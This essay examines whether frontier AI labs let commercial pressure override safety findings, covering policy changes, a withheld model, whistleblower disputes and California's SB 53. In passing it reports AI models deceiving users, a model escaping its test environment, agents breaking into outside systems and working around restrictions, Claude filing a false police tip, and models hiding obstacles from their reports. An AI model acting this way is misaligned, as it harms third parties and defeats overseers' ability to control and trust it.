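A less dangerous episode that same month fits the test better. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called wrong.

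Managers overrode the testers' objection, though it is less clear that the objection called for a delay, because the testers had no measurement to support their impression. User approval is valuable to a company, but managers may also have sincerely taken it as evidence that the model had improved. The testers were judging the model's general behaviour rather than catastrophic risk, so the episode shows a weakness in how OpenAI weighed warnings, not disregard for extinction risk. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

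### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once had a rule that should have made it difficult to put release dates ahead of safety findings. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. A test result could therefore stop a model without anyone having to persuade the sales department.

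Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model's dangers outgrow the protections | Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No general duty to pause |
| Protections | Each capability level had required protections | A public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets goals that are not hard commitments |
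| Reporting | Reports tied mainly to capability levels | Risk reports every three to six months, with rules for outside review |
| Competitors | From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if a rival had passed the same threshold without them | An appendix sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do |

Firstpost quotes the old wording from Anthropic's statement confirming that the company would no longer follow it. Time, which first reported the change, described one remaining promise to delay. It applies only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If they thought another lab was ahead, Anthropic could find a serious danger and have no duty under this promise to delay.

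The company was open about its commercial reasons, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in its statement. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises binding only one lab no longer made sense, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) adds his argument that Anthropic has to stay relevant to influence safety standards, and notes that the company had just raised $30 billion. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked in the policy and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

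Kaplan's argument depends on three assumptions: rivals would continue if Anthropic stopped, they would be less careful, and Anthropic would lose influence by falling behind. The first two are plausible. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, when it made the promise and presumably benefited from it. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so withdrawing it because of competition removes most of the assurance it gave.

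But this case lacks the first part of the test, because critics have not produced an evaluation result from February 2026 that required Anthropic to pause. The company removed a rule that would have made future findings automatically binding. That makes it easier to subordinate a finding later, but the removal did not itself subordinate one. Anthropic's powerful hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared only about six weeks after the change, which may look suspicious. Hacking ability alone would not have triggered the pause, though, because the old policy's formal thresholds concerned AI that automates AI research and weapons such as pathogens.

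Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Anthropic has also been revising its safety policy more often. It lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025, while versions 3.0 to 3.3 all took effect between February and May 2026. Frequent revisions can correct mistakes, but they leave outsiders unsure which rules will apply to the next model.

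OpenAI has changed its rules in a similar direction. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 it began another rewrite, which Constantin links to early signs that the Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The timing is a good reason to compare the old and new wording line by line, but it is not evidence that the rules became weaker, since OpenAI was adding safeguards that same month.

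### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson was unusually well placed to see safety findings subordinated to release dates. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He resigned and explained why in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026.

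Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

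OpenAI has defended the practice in a statement quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company no longer expects general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. It thinks that AI will improve through a series of systems and that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. On this view, the company was too cautious in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use.

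Which side is right depends on how much damage a first failure can do. Learning from mistakes does little harm when the mistake is an offensive answer that a developer can fix the next day. A break-in at another company does far more harm, and learning from mistakes is no use if the first one is a catastrophe. OpenAI can reply that keeping models in a laboratory also hides their faults. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, so more caution about public releases would not have prevented it.

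Robinson wants labs to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. Khlaaf and West made a related complaint, that labs borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering. Robinson describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

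The three-part test is hard to apply to his account, which describes a way of working more than a decision to ignore a particular finding. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. If that is accurate, a launch schedule can prevent objections without any manager overruling one, because staff never have time to form them. This would be at least as worrying as subordination, and it would leave no record of a refusal.

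Robinson's hiring of a public relations firm has little bearing on whether his description is accurate. He acknowledged hiring it and said the decision to speak was his alone. His experience of 12 launches makes him a strong witness on the pace of work, but he is a weaker one on whether nuclear-style planning would suit software that changes every few months.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also said it was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. These measures address the Hugging Face attack fairly directly, but he did not address the lack of outside expertise or the shortage of time. OpenAI did have a recent example of holding back a model.

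### The model OpenAI did not release

Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The model was also more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, so the company gave up a commercial improvement by withholding it.

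A company's decision to hold something back is good evidence against subordination only if staff found a danger, managers gave up something valuable because of it, and no law, government request, shortage or product defect would have been enough on its own to produce the same decision.

GPT-6.1 Astra clearly meets the first condition and partly meets the second. OpenAI lost a launch, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay set it back weeks rather than years. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They did about as well on most of its other alignment tests, but in two they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

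The third condition is harder to meet. OpenAI confirmed the decision one day before AI executives met President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show responsibility. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a planned publicity campaign less likely, though companies sometimes brief newspapers. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and after the Hugging Face break-in, another could have brought lawsuits.

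Even with these motives, the safety staff mattered. A manager who cares only about lawsuits still needs somebody to discover that the model is deceptive. If the staff had not run the tests, or had kept quiet about the results, OpenAI would have had no self-interested reason to stop. The case is therefore decent evidence that safety findings can change a launch when acting on them also suits the company, but much weaker evidence about what happens when safety and profit conflict.

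### Pauses, shortages and government requests

OpenAI's biggest act of restraint came in August 2026, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). An unreleased model had escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level. The company expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin.

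That figure is only loosely comparable to the 20% that the Superalignment team reportedly never received, because it measures the extra cost of supervising models, while the 20% was a share of the company's computing power for long-term research. But OpenAI accepted a large cost for safety after a model had attacked another company, when three years earlier it had apparently refused a much smaller one. The accident seems to have persuaded managers more than a team of researchers had.

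The pause also bears on Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise. In December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is close to Kaplan's. OpenAI wants labs to agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. Yet OpenAI says it had just paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models alone, and that this hurt it competitively. One lab can evidently pause for a short time, though this doesn't show that it could keep a pause up for a year.

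A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff and wanted other labs to join. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. A company short of capacity has less to lose from training fewer models, since it can use some of the chips to serve customers. But the strain came after Astra's launch, so it explains the September discussions better than the August pause.

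Sometimes a lab slows a release because the government asked it to. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A slow release under those circumstances is weak evidence of how much influence OpenAI's own staff had. They may have agreed with the officials, or even supplied the evidence that worried them, but the company had a strong reason to comply either way.

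### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

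Critics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger to advertise the product. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The company therefore didn't invent the danger, but the review doesn't establish how much restriction the danger justified.

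Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. It gained publicity, goodwill from the organisations it helped and protection from blame if criminals had misused the model. It may also have saved computing power, since the most capable models tend to be expensive to run. The restriction still looks like a real response to a finding, because a company that wanted only publicity could have announced the danger and sold the model anyway. Anthropic restricted the model after withdrawing its promise to pause, so a lab can show restraint without a binding rule, but without one, outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

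In the second case, Anthropic decided in October 2026 to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

This decision conflicted little with sales. It made some tests less realistic and probably slowed researchers down, but customers could still use Claude on the internet. Anthropic also had obvious legal reasons to act, since its models had interfered with government websites. It still acted late. Between 30 July and 9 September, it had already disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. In another July incident, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website,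 and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

If a researcher asked for the suspension in July and managers refused because it would delay a model, Anthropic subordinated safety to its release schedule in handling the incidents. If nobody asked, the safety staff overlooked a danger in their own tests. Or a researcher may have asked, and managers may have spent the time until October building safer test environments. The public can see the October decision but not the discussions before it, so the suspension is weak evidence for either side.

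### Resignations are public and most vetoes are not

Outsiders learn about these conflicts when staff publicise some of the decisions that angered them, or when companies publicise some of the launches they gave up. These cases are very unusual, since most objections lead to neither a resignation nor an announcement. Either an engineer fixes the problem, or a manager rejects the objection and the researcher goes back to work.

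Two labs could have the same public record even if one overrules its safety staff far more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety staff at each lab raise 100 objections. Managers at the first lab overrule 10, and one in five of those decisions becomes public, causing two scandals. Managers at the second overrule 60, but staff there have more to lose by speaking out, so only one in thirty becomes public, which also causes two scandals. If each lab then announces the three launch delays that make it look best, their public records are identical, although managers at the second lab overruled their staff six times as often.

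Lists of departures have the same weakness. Gizmodo's list of departures among OpenAI's safety leaders includes Leike in May 2024, Miles Brundage that October, Andrea Vallone about a year later, and then Heidecke. The turnover is striking, but people leave jobs for many reasons. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, for example, stepped down as OpenAI's head of preparedness in 2025 and became an intern on a team applying AI to health care. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson said he had helped prepare the next safety framework and would probably stay involved in some way.

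Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16, Fortune reported. That is a loss of about 47%, mostly within a year. Going by SignalFire's figures, about a third of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 left within two years. The safety group was small and the estimate comes from one person, but ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building.

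Even people who speak out often omit the details that the three-part test requires. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many specifics. The agreements may explain the omission, but readers cannot tell whether managers ignored a dangerous test result or disagreed with the signatories about how fast to move.

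OpenAI already has a process that could produce better evidence. Obsolete reported that the company had put all its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, this group advises on safeguards and launches, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. Without revealing technical secrets, OpenAI could publish how often each year the group recommended a delay or stronger safeguards, how often the decision-maker refused, and why. The count would still miss objections that staff never raised because they expected a refusal or, as in Robinson's account, had no time to think about them.

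## What safety staff are free to say

A safety researcher who thinks a launch is a mistake can object to managers, publish the evidence, or leave and explain why. If managers ignore the objection and a contract or review committee blocks the other two options, the researcher continues to improve the lab's reputation and can't withdraw that benefit.

Restraints on speech also change what outsiders can infer from silence. Suppose a reckless lab employs ten safety researchers, each with an independent 20% chance of objecting in public. The chance that nobody objects is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so silence from a lab's researchers would be fairly good evidence that the lab is not reckless. If a contract or fear of dismissal cuts each researcher's chance of objecting to 1%, the chance of silence rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from it. These numbers are invented,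 and real colleagues influence one another, but staff silence counts in a lab's favor only if the staff are free to speak.

### Gebru, Mitchell and a paper on language models

AI ethics researchers ran into this problem first. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that ever-larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed biases from more text than anyone could check, and produced text so fluent that readers might think the models understood it. Google was building such models, and its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

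Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once. She says the company fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline but needed two weeks. He also said it overlooked work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

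Mitchell then searched her work account, reportedly with an automated script, for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired her in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

Dean's complaints about the paper were routine in academic review, and authors usually answer such complaints by adding references, so they don't explain why the paper had to be withdrawn. The accusation against Mitchell is harder to judge, because companies have good reasons to forbid staff from copying private data. Even if she broke that rule, it is unclear whether Google would have fired someone who broke it for a purpose the company liked.

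The paper still came out in March 2021, and the dispute made it far better known. But the rest of Google's staff had seen that arguing with the company over a paper could end in losing their jobs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI restrained former employees' speech through their equity. Employees received part of their pay as equity that vests, meaning it becomes theirs after they have worked for a certain time. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox (whose reporting appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*) revealed an exit agreement that barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested, and Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide.

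*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The secrecy of these agreements probably did as much harm as the threat of losing money, because a journalist who noticed that former safety staff did not criticize OpenAI could not have known that some of them had promised not to.

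Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents signed by him and other executives suggested he had known, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Whether OpenAI ever took back equity matters less than he implied, because the threat alone could have kept former staff quiet.

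Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that, within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most people who had signed it. Quartz noted an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press for the reversal, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

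In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. If the whistleblowers described the agreements correctly, restricting what staff can tell regulators is much harder to defend than stopping them from giving secrets to competitors.

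### The "Right to Warn" letter

The June 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four promises:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
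3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth promise is the most contentious, because it leaves each employee to judge when the other channels have failed. An employee who judged badly might reveal details that help a rival or a criminal. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that staff should try a good anonymous process first, once one exists.

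Six of the letter's 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who gave his name. The group is small, but the pattern fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation. OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms only 12 days earlier, and this apparently did not reassure them enough.

### Papers that need permission

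A lab can also control what its researchers publish while they work there. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws.

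Delaying a paper on how to train a better model is ordinary commercial secrecy, and people who fear a race between labs might welcome it. Blocking an unfavourable safety comparison is different because it withholds information that customers and officials could have used. But a lab that cared only about looking better than its rivals would have been glad to publish the ChatGPT paper.

Economists at OpenAI made similar complaints. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened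 the scope of the research.

These economists were not catastrophic-risk staff, but a lab could control its safety papers in the same way. Even if every published paper were accurate, the collection could mislead readers, who would have no easy way to notice because they would not see the papers the lab held back.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had opened internal records on it to METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risk of losing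 control of AI.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they denied any wrongdoing. Each gave further details on social media.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job |
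| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked the IT department to end it, opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that the company said each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their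 work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

OpenAI's silence does not prove that it had no case, because employers often avoid publishing personnel details and the three have an obvious interest in leaving out anything that counts against them. But Korbak says managers did not tell even him which messages were at fault and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext.

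OpenAI also says its policies were clear, but in the letter the three say that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. An independent reviewer could compare the rules in force on a given day with what Korbak sent METR that day, and check whether colleagues who had shared similar information kept their jobs. The same comparison would have helped in Mitchell's case. Safety work involves so much confidential material that a company looking for a breach could probably find one in most people's records, so the important question is whether it enforces the rules evenly.

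Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information for an article in The Information about changes to Astra that made its reasoning harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their effort to get labs to jointly limit such changes. They had heard rumours about a leaked board memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

They worry most about the colleagues they left behind, who they say are now afraid to speak. This claim is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals. A researcher who does not know what Korbak did wrong can only be careful by talking to METR less. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside organisations, which would remove some of that uncertainty with very little effort.

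Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the company's motive is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation.

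### Unflattering reports and public warnings

Labs also publish a lot that embarrasses them. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models, and published the study in which users approved of conversations that seemed to distort their judgement. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack revealed how large the attack was and how badly OpenAI's agents had behaved, although the investigators called their work brief. OpenAI then reviewed 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny.

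Some of this candour was hard to avoid, because a company may discover that an AI agent has entered its systems and complain. Anthropic had no such reason to publish its study of users, so that study is better evidence of openness. Former staff can also speak more freely than they could in early 2024. David Robinson, for example, criticised OpenAI in The Atlantic just after leaving the company.

Current Anthropic employees spoke publicly about AI risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Nolan reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are. He added that developers can "nudge" their systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them, and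 that developers keep building partly because of commercial pressure.

Anthropic tolerated these posts while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when a company least wants its experts to say that it has no plan for its central technical problem. That is fairly strong evidence that its safety staff can voice alarming opinions. The July letter on pacing AI development is weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among its signatories, but OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too, so they were hardly defying their managers.

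### Does candour constrain a lab?

Hubinger's warning could make Anthropic more careful, or it could make the company look honest while it carries on as before. It could also do both, since a lawmaker might quote it in support of a strict law and a graduate might read it and apply to work there.

If the warning constrained Anthropic, at least one later decision should differ from what managers had planned. They might postpone a launch, stop a training run, move researchers to safety work or accept a binding rule they had opposed. If it only added to the company's credibility, the plans would stay the same, and recruiters or lobbyists might start citing the openness of its staff. Comparing the plans from the week before Hubinger's post with those from a month later would show which happened, as long as someone also checked what else had changed in that time.

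There is little public evidence on whether the warnings constrained the labs. Frontier labs' chief executives called for a slowdown within days, but they could do that without slowing their own work. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still working on more powerful models, and that OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. That run began before Coxon resigned, so its start cannot show that OpenAI disregarded the warnings. If OpenAI had stopped the run because of them, that would have been clear evidence of constraint.

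The kind of speech a lab tolerates also matters. A warning that AI in general might kill everyone does not identify a product that customers should avoid. A lab gives up more when it lets an employee argue publicly that a particular model should not have gone on sale, and the employee still has the same job and access to information a year later. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence falls between these two cases.

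Labs can also tolerate opinions more easily than the release of evidence. OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for how they handled information, not for their views, and that may be true. But outsiders who want to check a lab's claims need the information more than the views. If staff could freely predict disaster but risked their jobs by showing METR the test results, the lab would have very little accountability.

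### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some lab employees a legal right to disclose evidence, but only to certain people. Under the statute (reproduced by FindLaw), a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report reveals a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk.

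Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

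The rules on proof address a problem raised by the dismissals at Google and OpenAI, where outsiders couldn't tell whether the stated reason was real or a pretext. Suppose a lab fires a covered employee a month after she writes to the attorney general. She must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order against the lab must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence.

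Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those accused in the report. In LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the provision most relevant to safety-washing covers every employee. SB 53 forbids large labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California already protects employees who report breaches of the law to the authorities, so any employee who reports such a statement to them is protected.

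California's law still has large gaps, however. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. LawAI finds it unclear whether "covered employee" means most of a lab's technical staff or only part of its safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although labs often hire contractors to test models. If few people can use the anonymous reporting channel, a lab might also identify a reporter by elimination. The state can fine a lab at most $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, though an employee who sues can also win damages.

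SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet that threshold, so it was unclear then whether Anthropic's staff had any rights under the law.

The law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency, and it does not list METR as a permitted recipient. Hubinger's posts and Korbak's conversations therefore depended mainly on an employer's tolerance.

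Congress has considered broader rules. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it in August 2026, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a version that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its tests and reach another company's systems, SB 53 would have protected a report only if the employee had reason to believe that the result could be dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Grassley's bill would have required only a substantial and specific danger to the public.

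## Should researchers who fear catastrophe work at the labs?

Whistleblower laws help only if the labs employ people who would notice a danger and report it, which is one reason for researchers who fear a catastrophe to take jobs there. In the autumn of 2026, however, several people who had built AI systems or tried to make them safe left the labs or urged others to leave.

### The case for leaving

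Yoshua Bengio (2026) made the bluntest appeal for researchers to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He begins by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. This is motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they need to believe to carry on. He could not keep it up after ChatGPT came out, and he asks lab employees to examine their own choices with the same honesty.

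Bengio also argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. American companies say they must build self-improving AI before China does, and each believes it must beat its American rivals because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio replies that neither the companies nor the two countries are prepared to build such AI safely, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate it in time.

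Even if all of that is true, a safety researcher might do more good by staying, since the race could be even more dangerous without safety staff. The case for leaving also requires that departures slow the race or that the researchers accomplish more elsewhere. One alternative is LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that doesn't scheme and that respects safety instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero had raised $30 million by June 2025, and Bengio writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026. That is only about one seven-hundredth of what Anthropic has raised, and some critics think LawZero's AI will arrive too late to matter. But a good researcher probably makes more difference at a small organisation than as one of many at Anthropic.

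Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a dilemma among the safety researchers he knows. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if the companies continue, the researchers may take part in enormous harm. Benton thinks competition makes every lab spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

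Benton's reason for choosing METR is more specific than Bengio's for recommending LawZero. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and Benton doubts that politicians will have the will to restrain companies whose most advanced work outsiders cannot see. He wants to show that outsiders can check the labs. Even an honest employee cannot provide an independent check, so Benton had to leave to do this work.

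Jacob Coxon's resignation is a different case because he didn't work on safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon says he spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and improving this stage mostly makes models more capable. By resigning, Coxon stopped contributing to the race itself. Stanciuc adds that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, and that he considered the labs' safety work real but inadequate to the pressure on it.

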